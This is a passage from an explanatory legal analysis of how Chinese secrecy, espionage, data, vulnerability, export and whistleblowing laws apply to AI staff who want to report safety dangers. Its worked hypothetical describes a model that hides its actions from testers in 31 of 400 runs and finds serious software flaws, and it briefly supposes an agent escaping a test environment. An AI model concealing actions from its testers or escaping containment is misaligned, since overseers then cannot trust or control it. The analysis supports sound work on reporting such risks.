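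Even a life sentence can stay unknown for years. In 2001 a Shaanxi court sentenced Fan Baolin, a state security officer, to life imprisonment for sending six top secret documents to exiled activists. No human rights group knew about the case until another prisoner described it after his own release in 2007. The chip engineer's case became public only because the court chose it as a model case. That was 19 months after his detention, and the court did not name his former employer. A court has less reason to publicise the conviction of someone whose warning was accurate.

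A lack of cases may also have more reassuring explanations. Perhaps few employees have sent warnings abroad, and employers may prefer to dismiss those who do. A prosecution would also draw attention to the danger the employee reported.

### The Counter-Espionage Law

The National People's Congress' revised *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in force since 1 July of that year, covers more than Article 111. Under its Article 4(3), espionage includes stealing, spying out, or illegally buying or supplying state secrets, intelligence, or any other "document, data, material or article" that bears on the country's security or interests. Article 4(3) doesn't require the foreign party to be an intelligence service or the data to be secret or unpublished.

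Article 4(3) requires a connection between the sender and the foreign party. It covers foreign organisations and individuals, people they instigate or fund, and Chinese people who act "in collusion" with them. An unsolicited email to a stranger is hard to describe as collusion, but the description fits much better if the recipient replies with a list of further tests and the sender runs them. An investigator might also treat a researcher who has accepted a grant from a foreign AI safety organisation as "funded" by it, even if the grant had nothing to do with the disclosure.

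Article 111 covers only state secrets and intelligence, so supplying other data should normally lead to administrative penalties. Under Article 54, the penalties for espionage that isn't a crime are a warning or up to 15 days' detention, with a fine of up to RMB 50,000, or the fine alone. The fine can be higher if the person gained more than RMB 50,000. The same penalties apply to anyone who knowingly helps, such as a colleague who copies the files. The state security authorities can also fine an organisation up to RMB 500,000.

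The line between the two kinds of data is unclear, because any unpublished data that bears on national security may already be intelligence. Under Article 38, when a case may involve a crime, the secrecy administration determines whether the data is a state secret or intelligence. Its finding therefore strongly influences whether an engineer faces 15 days in detention or years in prison.

The investigators' powers matter even if they never bring a charge. With approval from a city-level official, they can inspect electronic devices and obtain relevant files. They can summon a person for questioning, for up to 24 hours in complex cases, and people must answer truthfully in an espionage investigation. Under Article 33, the national security ministry can stop a citizen from leaving China if the person may harm national security once abroad. The article also lets a provincial bureau stop anyone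 it suspects of espionage from leaving, including a foreigner. The ministry's power requires no past violation, so the ministry could use it against a researcher who has disclosed nothing yet.

Article 55 allows a lighter penalty, or none, for people who turn themselves in. An engineer who regrets sending an email could use this provision, but only by admitting to conduct that investigators might not have considered espionage.

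### Software vulnerabilities

Evaluators who test whether a model can hack often find real flaws in other companies' software. Since 1 September 2021, Chinese rules have controlled whom they may tell. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a note from the law firm Han Kun, explains that people who look for flaws may not give undisclosed information about them to any foreign party except the product's provider. If a Chinese model finds a serious flaw in an American web browser, the evaluator may warn the browser's maker but may not send the details to a foreign AI safety institute as evidence of what the model can do.

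The rules also restrict publication inside China. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the provider has dealt with it, unless they first assess it with the provider and report to the authorities. They may not release tools made for exploiting flaws or deliberately exaggerate the danger. During major national events they need the police ministry's approval to publish at all.

It is less clear whether a weakness in the AI model itself counts as a vulnerability. An attack that makes a chatbot reveal its users' data probably does, since it resembles an ordinary software flaw. A tendency to deceive testers probably doesn't. If a weakness counts and the evaluator's employer made the model, the employer is the provider, so the evaluator can't tell anyone abroad about the weakness before it is published. If the employer built its product on a foreign company's model and the flaw is in that model,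 the foreign company is presumably the model's provider and can be told the details.

Providers must report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. In *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) infer that researchers must also report flaws they find in other companies' code. They cite the news that regulators suspended Alibaba Cloud for failing to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program. They also trace how reports to the industry ministry can reach a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, which has a history of seeking early access to software flaws. An official report could therefore give a dangerous finding to an organisation that might exploit it before the product's maker fixes it.

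The penalties are mild compared with those in the Criminal Law. Duan and Xie list a warning first, then a fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 if the person refuses to correct the violation or causes serious consequences. But an undisclosed flaw in a power company's software also concerns national security, so an engineer who sent details of it abroad could be charged with supplying intelligence.

### Foreign courts and law enforcement

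Some employees may want to give evidence to a foreign authority instead of a journalist. Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies any data stored in China without approval from the Chinese authorities. The article begins with foreign requests for data, but the ban is not limited to requested data, so it seems to cover files an employee volunteers.

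A foreign AI safety institute that only does research is not a law enforcement body, but a regulator that can fine AI companies may well be one, because the Chinese term (执法) commonly covers agencies that enforce regulations as well as the police. An employee who answers a regulator's questions from memory might argue that they provided no stored data, but that wouldn't help against a charge under Article 111, which covers information in any form.

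Under Article 48, anyone who breaks the ban can receive a warning and a fine of RMB 100,000 to 1 million, or RMB 1 million to 5 million if the consequences are serious. When an organisation breaks it, the staff responsible face lower fines, of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 in ordinary cases. Read literally, this means an engineer who sends the data acting alone could face a higher fine than one who sends it on a manager's orders. The law doesn't specify which authority gives approval, and an employee who applied for it would have to tell officials what they wanted to disclose and to whom.

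## Reporting a safety concern inside China

An AI employee who reports a danger to a manager or a Chinese regulator avoids the offences that depend on a foreign recipient, and the export rules rarely apply either. It is less certain whether anyone has to act on the report or whether the employer can dismiss the person who made it. A factory worker who reports a faulty boiler has a fairly good legal position, but an evaluator who reports a dangerous model has a much weaker one.

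### Company procedures

No large Chinese AI developer appears to have published a full whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, scored nine developers from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good policy, such as anonymous reporting and protection against retaliation. DeepSeek and Z.ai averaged 0.0 and Alibaba 0.5, while the US developer Anthropic averaged 5.7. The French developer Mistral also averaged 0.5, so the problem isn't limited to China. The institute gave a zero wherever it had no information, and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions in the institute's survey.

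The institute gave Alibaba's code of ethics 7 points for the range of misconduct it covers, but none for confidentiality, anonymous reporting or AI safety. The institute links to the version that Alibaba filed with the US securities regulator in 2014, years before the company released its first Qwen model.

Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax are listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Its governance code requires listed companies either to let staff raise concerns with a board committee in confidence and anonymously, or to explain why they don't. These companies may therefore have channels that the institute didn't find. But the company's obligations under the code are to the exchange, and the code gives employees no remedy if a channel fails.

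Several developers have also signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, a voluntary pledge to assess the risks of new applications, such as agents, and share the findings with the public. Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu (Z.ai) and DeepSeek's Beijing company ("DeepQuest" in the English translation) were among the first to sign. An employee can quote this commitment to a manager who wants to suppress a result, but it doesn't entitle the employee to publish the result, because the company made the promise and decides how to keep it.

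If a manager has ignored a concern, the company's ethics committee is probably the best place to take it. The government issued a final trial version of its AI ethics rules in April 2026. The draft in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* required organisations that create AI models to set up a review committee or outsource the work. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes outside service centres and government-led expert reviews as two further tiers.

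Under the general science ethics rules, in force since December 2023, such a committee also receives complaints about ethical problems in the organisation's research and helps to investigate them. Its members must include people from outside the organisation. Highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks need an additional expert review. An evaluator who learns that management skipped this review can cite a specific violation, which is harder to dismiss than a general worry.

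CMS notes that if an employee's internal report suggests a crime, Article 110 of the Criminal Procedure Law could oblige the company to notify the authorities. That duty doesn't arise if a model is dangerous but nobody has committed a crime. No general law requires a manager to answer the employee or delay the model's release.

The best-known internal complaint at a Chinese AI developer was about sexual assault, not AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), an Alibaba employee went public in August 2021 after the company ignored her internal complaint that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her. Her post spread on the company's intranet and on social media, and Alibaba dismissed the manager. That November it also dismissed her, reportedly for spreading falsehoods that damaged the company.

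The allegation was contested, and a court might treat a technical warning differently. But the case shows that a promise of no retaliation may not help an employee once a complaint becomes public. The institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai.

### Complaints to the Cyberspace Administration

The Cybersecurity Law lets any person or organisation report conduct that endangers cybersecurity to the Cyberspace Administration, the telecoms regulator or the police. The department that receives the report must deal with it promptly or pass it to the right authority, and must keep the informant's details confidential and protect their lawful rights. The Data Security Law has a similar provision for breaches of its own rules. An engineer who learns that a firm has unlawfully trained a model on core data could use it.

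A firm that releases a model knowing that it helps strangers break into networks may be "endangering cybersecurity". A model that lies to its testers is harder to fit into that phrase, unless the deception also threatens a network. Singh (2025), in Business Standard, reported on the plan to add AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The legislature passed the amendment in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The new article supports AI research and calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives staff no new right to report.

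The 2023 rules on generative AI services let users complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the law. An employee who uses the product presumably counts as a user. But the rules don't cover models that a company has not offered to the public in China, so the employee can't use this provision before a release, when a warning would be most useful.

The Cyberspace Administration runs a reporting centre for illegal and harmful online information, with a website and a hotline, 12377. It is designed for complaints about content such as pornography, fraud and rumours. It suits a report about a chatbot that gives people instructions for making a weapon, but not an explanation of how a training method taught a model to resist shutdown, and the centre's staff may not know which office should handle the latter.

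The regulator has a clearer reason to act if the company broke a filing rule. A developer must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before offering a public AI service that can influence public opinion. Under the 2022 rules on algorithms, the Administration can cancel a filing if the company supplied false materials and, in serious cases, fine the company RMB 10,000 to 100,000.

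An evaluator who knows that management altered a test result for the filing can therefore report an illegal act as well as a danger. The trade secret exception for reports to state bodies also covers such a report, unless the material is a state secret.

Official confidentiality may not protect the evaluator's identity. If only five people saw the original result, the company can guess who reported it as soon as the regulator asks about it. None of these cybersecurity, data or AI rules forbids the company from dismissing that person.

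### Informants in other fields

In September 2019 the State Council issued *国务院关于加强和规范事中事后监管的指导意见* (2019), a guiding opinion to ministries and provinces on how officials should supervise businesses. Item 16 calls for systems for "whistleblowers" (吹哨人) and internal informants, with large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or "major risks and hidden dangers".

The reference to risks matters for AI because a dangerous model may not break any rule. But the opinion is an instruction to officials and gives employees no rights they can enforce against an employer. It also directs regulators to leave room for new technologies to develop, while strictly supervising those with great potential for harm.

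Several regulators followed with their own schemes. Xinhua's *China encourages whistleblowing to improve market regulation* (2019) reported in December 2019 that the market regulator would encourage company insiders to report violations and strengthen their protection. The environment ministry's *关于实施生态环境违法行为举报奖励制度的指导意见* (2020) also encourages reports from insiders. Informants are expected to identify the polluter and the violation, and those who give their real names receive a reward once officials have confirmed the facts.

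| Field | What people may report | Reward | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work safety | Accident hazards and breaches of safety law | RMB 3,000 to 300,000 for major hazards, under 2018 rules | The employer may not cut pay or dismiss staff for reporting the firm's safety problems |
| Securities | Suspected breaches of securities law | Available to informants who give their names | The employer may not dismiss staff or otherwise retaliate |
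| Market regulation | Serious breaches, for instance in food, drugs or product safety | Up to RMB 1 million, under 2021 rules | Confidentiality |
| Environment | Pollution offences | Available to informants who give their names | Officials must protect informants' lawful rights |
| Cybersecurity and data | Conduct endangering cybersecurity, or breaches of data law | None in the two laws | Confidentiality and protection of lawful rights |

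No comparable scheme for AI is publicly known. An AI employee can still use one of the other schemes if the facts fit. The Work Safety Law applies to AI developers as it does to other businesses, but it aims to prevent accidents in a firm's own operations. An engineer at a power company who finds that an AI control system might cause an explosion could rely on the law's protection against dismissal. An engineer at the firm that built the system probably couldn't, unless the danger also arose in that firm's own operations.

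The Securities Law could help staff at developers listed in mainland China, such as iFlytek, which trades in Shenzhen. Hiding a serious model failure from investors might breach the disclosure rules if the failure was likely to move the share price. The market regulator handles false advertising, so an evaluator could report a company that advertises safety results its own tests contradict. Both routes depend on what the company told people, so neither gives regulators a reason to examine a danger the company never mentioned.

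CMS warns that a regulator may reclaim a reward and impose further sanctions if the informant supplied falsified information. An honest mistake is different from falsification, but an evaluator who reports a prediction about what a model might do should label it as a prediction and attach the test conditions.

A dismissed employee without special protection can still go to labour arbitration, normally within a year. The employer has to prove the reason for the dismissal, such as a serious breach of company rules. If it can't, the employee can ask for the job back or take compensation at twice the statutory severance. Statutory severance is one month's pay for each year of service, so someone with three years at the firm would get six months' pay. Many AI engineers would get less, because the law caps the monthly figure at three times the local average wage. The employer may have another breach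 to cite, such as the employee sending test logs to a private email account.

### The experts' draft AI law

A group of Chinese scholars has proposed a remedy for most of these gaps. The group, led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, released version 3.0 of its model AI law on 29 March 2025. Article 70 of the new version deals with whistleblowers, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

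The article covers people who report potential major harms, security risks or legal violations, such as deliberately distorting security assessment results. Developers, providers and users of AI would have to set up internal reporting mechanisms, and the central departments in charge of AI would have to open dedicated channels for whistleblowers. The article prohibits institutions from retaliating and sets penalties for those that do.

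Unlike existing law, this would cover an evaluator's report of a risk even if the company had broken no rule, and would bar the employer from punishing the evaluator for making it. With dedicated channels, the evaluator would also not have to send a technical warning to a hotline for online content. The newsletter's summary mentions only channels within companies and the government. It doesn't mention protection for someone who goes to a newspaper or a foreign safety institute, or how the article would treat trade secrets or state secrets.

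The draft is only a proposal. Concordia calls it an influential expert recommendation but stresses that it is not an official draft and that the timing of any national law is uncertain. Contributors to a *Forum* on version 1.0, published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, were equally cautious about its connection to any eventual law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed an AI law, but the plan for 2025 did not.

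No 2026 legislative plan is known to include Zhou's text or Article 70. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a 2026 guide for lawyers, reports that China still has no unified AI law and prefers narrow rules on particular technologies. One of those rules could in principle include a whistleblower clause, but a ministry couldn't add one on its own initiative, because the Legislation Law requires higher authority for new duties on employers.

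### MOFCOM's procedure for reporting exports

In the meantime, MOFCOM has published a detailed procedure for reporting a different problem, suspected illegal exports of strategic minerals that count as dual-use items. Announcement No. 26 (2026), dated 24 June, gives every organisation and individual the right to report such exports. Its stated purpose is to make full use of "social oversight" to crack down on violations.

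The announcement lists what to report, starting with exports that have no licence, exceed the terms of a licence or involve prohibited items. CMS lists others, including taking a product apart to avoid needing a licence, sending goods through a third country, trading with an entity on the control list, and knowingly providing customs, courier or financial services to an illegal exporter. The announcement also covers the informal technology transfers described earlier, such as joint research.

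All of these involve something leaving China. A mine engineer who sees a colleague send a processing method to a foreign firm has a government procedure to follow, but an evaluator who sees a dangerous model go on sale in China has no such procedure. The announcement also doesn't cover AI.

The difference exists partly because the ministry isn't responsible for product safety. It would matter more to AI staff if the ministry extended the procedure to the AI technologies in the October 2026 draft. A colleague could then use the procedure to report an engineer who had sent restricted evaluation software to a foreign institute as part of a warning. The Export Control Law lets anyone report a suspected breach and requires the authorities to keep the informant's identity confidential, so a colleague can already report the engineer if the material sent contains a dual-use item.

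### Two doctors who gave health warnings

No one is publicly known to have used any of these routes to report an AI danger. The closest examples of Chinese employees warning about public safety come from medicine.

Jiang Yanyong was a retired surgeon at a leading military hospital in Beijing when SARS spread through the city in 2003. On 3 April the health minister announced that Beijing had 12 cases and three deaths. Jiang knew from colleagues that a single military hospital had about 60 SARS patients. He wrote to the state broadcaster and to Phoenix TV in Hong Kong, but neither reported it. The US magazine Time published his account on 8 April. On 20 April the health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts, and the official number of cases in the city rose from 37 to 339.

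The authorities never announced a charge or penalty against Jiang over SARS. Prosecutors might well have had a case against him, because the secrecy rules of the period made unpublished figures on some epidemics state secrets. Chinese newspapers praised him for a time, but his military superiors restricted his contact with the press.

In June 2004 the Chinese authorities detained Jiang Yanyong for about seven weeks, after he wrote to the leadership asking it to reconsider its verdict on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. They published no legal ground for the detention and never reversed or apologised for it. Because the detention followed his letter about Tiananmen, it is weak evidence of how officials punish health warnings. But his reputation for having been right about SARS didn't protect him a year later.

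On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a private chat group of former classmates that seven people linked to a seafood market had SARS, and shared a patient's laboratory report. Within about an hour he corrected himself, writing that the virus was a coronavirus whose exact type was still unknown. He asked the group not to pass the message on, but screenshots soon spread online.

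On 3 January 2020 the police had him sign a letter of reprimand (训诫书). In it they accused him of making untrue statements that had seriously disturbed social order, and cited the Public Security Administration Punishments Law without naming an article. They also asked whether he could stop and whether he understood the consequences, and he wrote that he could and that he understood. The law sets penalties for spreading rumours or giving false alarms about epidemics to disturb public order, but a reprimand of this kind isn't one of them.

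Li died of COVID-19 on 7 February. After a public outcry, the National Supervisory Commission, China's top anti-corruption body, sent investigators to Wuhan. On 19 March they found that the police had issued the letter improperly and had not followed the correct procedure. The Wuhan police withdrew the letter the same day, apologised to Li's family and disciplined two officers. In April the provincial government named him a martyr.

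The reversal came 11 weeks after the reprimand and six weeks after his death. By then nobody could dispute that the outbreak was real. An engineer who warns that a model could help someone attack a power grid may wait years for confirmation, or may never get it because the warning prevented the attack. The company could deny the claim, and the police would have little basis for judging who was right.

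Li's case also shows that officials can punish a warning without using secrecy law. Since January 2026, the revised punishments law has expressly required intent for the offence of spreading rumours, which should protect honest mistakes better than the old wording did. The maximum penalty is still ten days' detention, and the ban on falsely reporting a "danger" (险情) could cover an AI risk as easily as a flood. Separately, under the Criminal Law, people who make up dangers or epidemics and spread them online, or who knowingly spread such inventions, face up to three years in prison, or up to seven if the consequences are serious. An evaluator with a genuine test result hasn't made anything up, but may have to show the result to prove it.

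Both epidemics led to better reporting rules in public health. In May 2003 the State Council gave everyone the right to report hidden dangers to public health, and to report to a higher level of government any officials who neglected their duties. The Infectious Diseases Law, as revised in 2025, rewards people who promptly report an outbreak and protects them from liability if investigators later rule the outbreak out. The state added this protection only after both epidemics, and AI staff have none for a false alarm.

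### Incidents that companies must report

Companies must report some events to the authorities, regardless of what their staff do. The Cyberspace Administration's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, give ordinary network operators four hours to report incidents above a set level of seriousness to the administration's provincial office. These include leaks of more than a million people's personal information. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, have one hour. An operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none.

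These rules cover harm to networks, systems or data. If an AI agent escapes from a test environment and damages another company's servers, the developer may have to report it. If testers show that the agent could escape but stop the test before it does, there is no incident to report under these rules. The 2023 rules on generative AI also require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, retrain the model where necessary and inform the authorities. That duty concerns what a public service produces, so it doesn't apply to dangerous abilities in an unreleased model.

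The company has the duty to report, and an employee who contacts the regulator doesn't fulfil it for the company. Staff can still cite the duty internally. For example, an engineer who finds that a chatbot has leaked user data can remind a reluctant manager of the deadline and the lighter penalty for prompt reports.

### The planned channel between China and the US

Chinese and US officials plan to tell each other about serious AI incidents. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the US in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that, before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, economic officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings.

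The two governments then announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in the White House's use of "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or mentions companies or their employees.

The channel was still only a plan in mid-November. According to the Phoenix TV report *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 11 November that he hoped to build the channel with China and exchange standards for testing large models. He expected talks on this around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. A few days later, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements didn't specify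 who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Even a working channel between the two governments would give Chinese AI staff no right to use it. An engineer would first have to persuade the company or a regulator to take the danger seriously, and officials might hesitate to pass on a warning that revealed how advanced a Chinese model was. An employee who wrote directly to the US side would be supplying information to a foreign government, and the agreement that set up the channel would be no defence.

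The channel could still help indirectly. A Chinese official responsible for sending alerts would need to hear about dangerous findings, and might ask developers to report them before any harm occurs. A concerned employee would then have a government office with a reason to want the report, which no existing route clearly provides. The two governments have not announced any requirement that China set up such an office or protect the people who contact it.

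## One safety finding sent to four recipients

A single disclosure can fall under several of these laws at once. The example below is hypothetical, and no known case has tested its conclusions.

An engineer in Hangzhou works for a private Chinese AI lab that is about to release a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The engineer finds that the model hides some of its actions from testers and discovers serious, unpatched flaws in widely used software. Managers have seen the results and kept the release date. The engineer's file has five parts:

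- a one-paragraph warning that the model does both things and that the lab plans to release it anyway;
- test scores, showing that the model hid an action in 31 of 400 runs and found 12 serious flaws;
- methods and code, meaning the prompts, the software that lets the model scan and attack a target, and a description of each flaw;
- training details, including the architecture, the data mix and the training step that the engineer blames for the concealment;
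- the lab's minutes of a meeting where ministry officials heard about the flaws and didn't object to the release.

The engineer is a Chinese citizen whose contract has an ordinary confidentiality clause. The lab has no state contracts and did not train the model on "core" or "important" data. Nobody has marked any of the file as secret. The flaws are in ordinary software, so nothing in the file is on the dual-use list.

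In the table, "lawful" means no law forbids the disclosure on an ordinary reading. "Uncertain" means the answer depends on a disputed reading or on a fact the engineer can't check. "Prohibited" means at least one law forbids it fairly clearly. The labels cover passing the information on, not copying it. An employer might still dismiss someone for a lawful disclosure.

| Part of the file | Employer | Chinese regulator | Public in China | Foreign journalist or safety institute |
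|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain warning | Lawful (company access rules) | Lawful (right to report cybersecurity dangers) | Uncertain (trade secrets, confidentiality clause) | Uncertain (supplying intelligence) |
| Test scores | Lawful (company access rules) | Lawful (trade secret exception for reports to state bodies) | Uncertain (trade secrets) | Uncertain (trade secrets sent abroad, supplying intelligence) |
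| Methods and code | Lawful (company access rules) | Lawful (same exception) | Prohibited (software vulnerability rules, trade secrets) | Prohibited (software vulnerability rules, trade secrets sent abroad) |
| Training details | Lawful (company access rules) | Uncertain (limits of the same exception) | Prohibited (trade secrets) | Prohibited (trade secrets sent abroad) |
| Minutes | Lawful (company access rules) | Uncertain (confidentiality promise to the ministry, limits of the same exception) | Uncertain (same promise, trade secrets) | Uncertain, close to prohibited (supplying intelligence) |

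None of the twenty answers depends on the export laws. Sending code abroad might also violate them, because the current technology export catalogue restricts tools for finding vulnerabilities, but it is unclear whether emailing code without payment counts as an export.

The October 2026 draft wouldn't change the answers either, because trade secret law already forbids sending the model's training details abroad. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which is over the draft's size limit, and it can't use the exclusion for public technology until its release. Adopting the draft would mainly give MOFCOM a stronger reason to investigate and to seek an exit ban.

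### Why eight answers are uncertain

The warning contains two claims, that the model hides its actions from testers and that it finds serious flaws in widely used software. The first is worrying, but its link to national security is indirect. The second is riskier to send abroad, because a model that finds such flaws could threaten any ministry or power company that uses the software. That brings the claim closer to the Supreme People's Court's definition of intelligence, though no known ruling has settled whether a general warning meets that definition.

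Posting the same warning in China raises less serious questions, mainly about the unannounced release date and the lab's rules on what staff may publish.

The main question about the scores is whether they have commercial value. A rival gains very little from learning that a model hid its actions in about 8% of runs, but the trade secret rules set a low bar for value. The answer should be the same whoever receives the scores, but the threshold that keeps many leaks inside China from being crimes doesn't apply if the recipient is foreign.

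For a disclosure to the regulator, the trade secret exception depends on whether the disclosure is necessary. The code qualifies because an official needs it to check the finding. The training step that may have caused the concealment arguably qualifies too, but the data mix and most of the architecture don't help anyone judge the danger. If the engineer sends all the training details, the lab could argue that most of them were unnecessary.

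The minutes combine the lab's information with the ministry's. The rules on work secrets bind the ministry, not a private lab that holds no state secrets, but the lab may have promised confidentiality. Sending the minutes to the ministry reveals nothing new to it. Sending them to another body, as a complaint that officials ignored a danger, is harder to assess. Article 41 of China's constitution supports the engineer, because it gives citizens the right to report officials' dereliction of duty to the relevant state bodies. But Chinese courts don't normally decide cases directly on the constitution, so the right is more useful for arguing that the report was legitimate than as a legal defence.

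The minutes are probably the most dangerous of the uncertain items to send abroad. They record what officials knew about a security problem and what they did about it, which is similar to the information in the cases of Shi Tao and Zheng Enchong. They also would not help a foreign researcher reproduce the finding.

The answers in the regulator's column also depend on the file containing no state secrets. According to NPC Observer's comparison of the texts, Article 29 of the State Secrets Law bans state secrets from private communications and forbids sending them over the internet without approved protection. It has no exception for messages to officials. If the secrecy administration later decided that the description of the flaws was a state secret, an ordinary email to a regulator could become a breach. Such a decision seems unlikely for unmarked material from a private lab, but the engineer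 can't rule it out.

### A journalist, an institute and a software maker

The table treats foreign journalists and safety institutes alike because the main offences apply to both in the same way. But disclosure to an institute may create further problems if the institute is part of a government agency, asks the engineer to run more tests, or is on MOFCOM's export control list of foreign entities.

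On 29 June 2026, for example, MOFCOM listed 20 Japanese entities, including the National Institute for Defense Studies, according to a translation by Sinocism (2026). The listing wouldn't affect the invented file, which contains no dual-use items. But if one of the flaws were in an encryption product, the attack code might be a dual-use item, and the ban would also apply to foreigners who passed it on to a listed entity. A February 2026 order against 20 other Japanese entities forbids foreign organisations and individuals to provide them with dual-use items from China, according to the copy on the Chinese news portal 网易, *商务部:将20家日本实体列入出口管制管控名单* (2026). A European university that received the code could breach such an order by sharing it with a listed institute.

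The foreign maker of a flawed product is a safer recipient than the journalist or the institute, because the software vulnerability rules let the engineer tell it about the flaw. That permission doesn't cover the rest of the file, and the lab might still object that the engineer had no authority to contact the maker. But if the maker fixes the flaw before the model is released, that removes part of the danger.

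### If the lab has a defence contract

A defence contract makes the lab a unit that involves state secrets, but it doesn't make everything in the lab secret. If the engineer found the problem in ordinary testing and the contract concerns a different system, most of the table stays the same. The lab's own duty to protect work secrets might now cover the minutes. Under Article 35 of the State Secrets Law, the lab would also have to check material for secrets before publishing it.

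Most of the answers change if the engineer found the problem while testing the model for the military. Any part of the file that restates the military's classified requirements is a state secret from the start. The engineer could share that part only with people cleared to know it, who may not include the company's ethics committee. A regulator not among them would need approval to see it, and the engineer would be prohibited from publishing it or disclosing it abroad. A one-line warning that repeated nothing classified might fall outside these restrictions, but the engineer would be relying on their own judgement of what was secret.

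Article 37 also requires organs and units to follow special state procedures when they give secrets to foreign parties, to organisations that foreign parties have set up in China, or to foreign staff who need them for work. A memo to a foreign safety lead in the same office would be lawful in the original example but might be a leak here.

The export rules also become stricter. In CSET's translation, the current catalogue prohibits exporting information security technologies that involve state secrets and are used in China's government, financial, industrial or research sectors, and it lists "security threat detection technology" as an example. Scanning software that the lab built for a classified state system could fit this entry, and MOFCOM can't license exports of prohibited technology.

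The draft's ban on exporting agents built for defence might not apply, because a general-purpose model that also has a military customer wouldn't clearly meet the "specially or mainly" condition.

### If the employer approves publication

If the lab agrees to publish a paper with the warning and the scores, they are no longer trade secrets and the engineer breaks no duty of confidentiality. Once the paper is out, discussing it with a foreign journalist is also much safer, because its contents are public. If the engineer sends the journalist the scores a week before publication, they are "not yet public" and could still be intelligence, even though the lab has approved the paper.

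The lab can't waive rules that protect other people or the state. The software vulnerability rules would still limit what it could publish about the flaws, and if it had promised confidentiality, it would need the ministry's agreement to publish the minutes. A private company's approval also can't declassify a state secret. Under Article 20 of the State Secrets Law, formal publication lifts secrecy only when an organ or unit decides to publish a matter it had kept secret in its own work.

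Export law matters more in this variation than in the original example, because trade secret law no longer forbids the disclosure. The lab would need a licence under the current catalogue to give a foreign institute its scanning software. The MOFCOM spokesperson promised further help under the draft with technology sharing between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. An institute in a member country might therefore get the lab's tools more easily than one elsewhere, but the spokesperson didn't mention safety warnings in that promise, and the lab would still have to apply for a licence.

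The lab could also publish the entire model, as DeepSeek and MiniMax have done with theirs after registering. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) covers both the draft's controls on cyberattack tools and Z.ai's release of a downloadable model. After an open release, foreign researchers could test the hypothetical model for concealment. A company may therefore lawfully release a dangerous model to the public even though its employee may not send the training details that explain the danger.

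### If the engineer works in Singapore

Suppose the engineer is still a Chinese citizen but works for the lab's Singapore subsidiary, which already holds the file lawfully. Singapore law would probably govern the employment contract. Some Chinese rules would no longer apply, because the Data Security Law's ban on giving stored data to foreign authorities and the Export Control Law's limit on sharing export control information bind people in China.

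The technology export catalogue is also less likely to apply. The spokesperson's test for the draft is whether restricted technology moves out of China, and giving a journalist a file that was already in Singapore does not do that. The company may have needed a licence to send the file to Singapore, though. That creates a problem inside the firm, because a colleague in Hangzhou who sends the scanning software to a Singapore manager could be exporting restricted technology to a separate company.

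The most serious offences still apply. Under Article 7 of the Criminal Law, Chinese citizens are liable for crimes they commit abroad, although the authorities may decline to pursue those with a maximum sentence of three years or less. The main offences of passing information to foreigners are above that limit. Article 111 normally carries five to ten years, and up to five in minor cases, while supplying trade secrets carries up to five years in ordinary cases. A Singaporean colleague is in a better position because Article 8 covers foreigners abroad only for crimes against China or its citizens that carry a minimum sentence of at least three years and that local law also punishes. Article 111 meets the three-year condition in normal cases but not in minor ones, and supplying trade secrets doesn't meet it in ordinary cases.

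The main practical difference is that the Chinese authorities can't easily detain the engineer in Singapore. They could act if the engineer returned to China, as they did with the Manus founders, so a Singapore job only delays most of the risk for someone who plans to go home.

### How the laws compare

None of the laws has a known exception for disclosing an AI danger to the public or to someone abroad. They differ in what triggers them, whom they bind and whether publication ends the restriction.

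| Rule | What triggers it | Who is bound | Effect of publication | Nearest thing to a safety exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret law | The information is not public, has commercial value and the firm protects it | Anyone who breaks a duty of secrecy, and third parties who should know | Ends secrecy, but doesn't excuse the person who leaked it | Reports to state bodies |
| State Secrets Law | Classification, or possibly a later appraisal | Every citizen, with extra duties for secret-related personnel | Formal publication by the responsible body ends secrecy | None, though staff can report wrongful classification |
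| Work secrets | A state body produces or obtains the matter in its work, and a leak would do some harm | State bodies and units that involve state secrets | No rule made public | None |
| Export Control Law | A listed item, a temporary control or a known risk, plus a transfer abroad or to a foreigner | Exporters and, in the definition of export, Chinese citizens | The control list excludes technology already in the public domain | Basic research |
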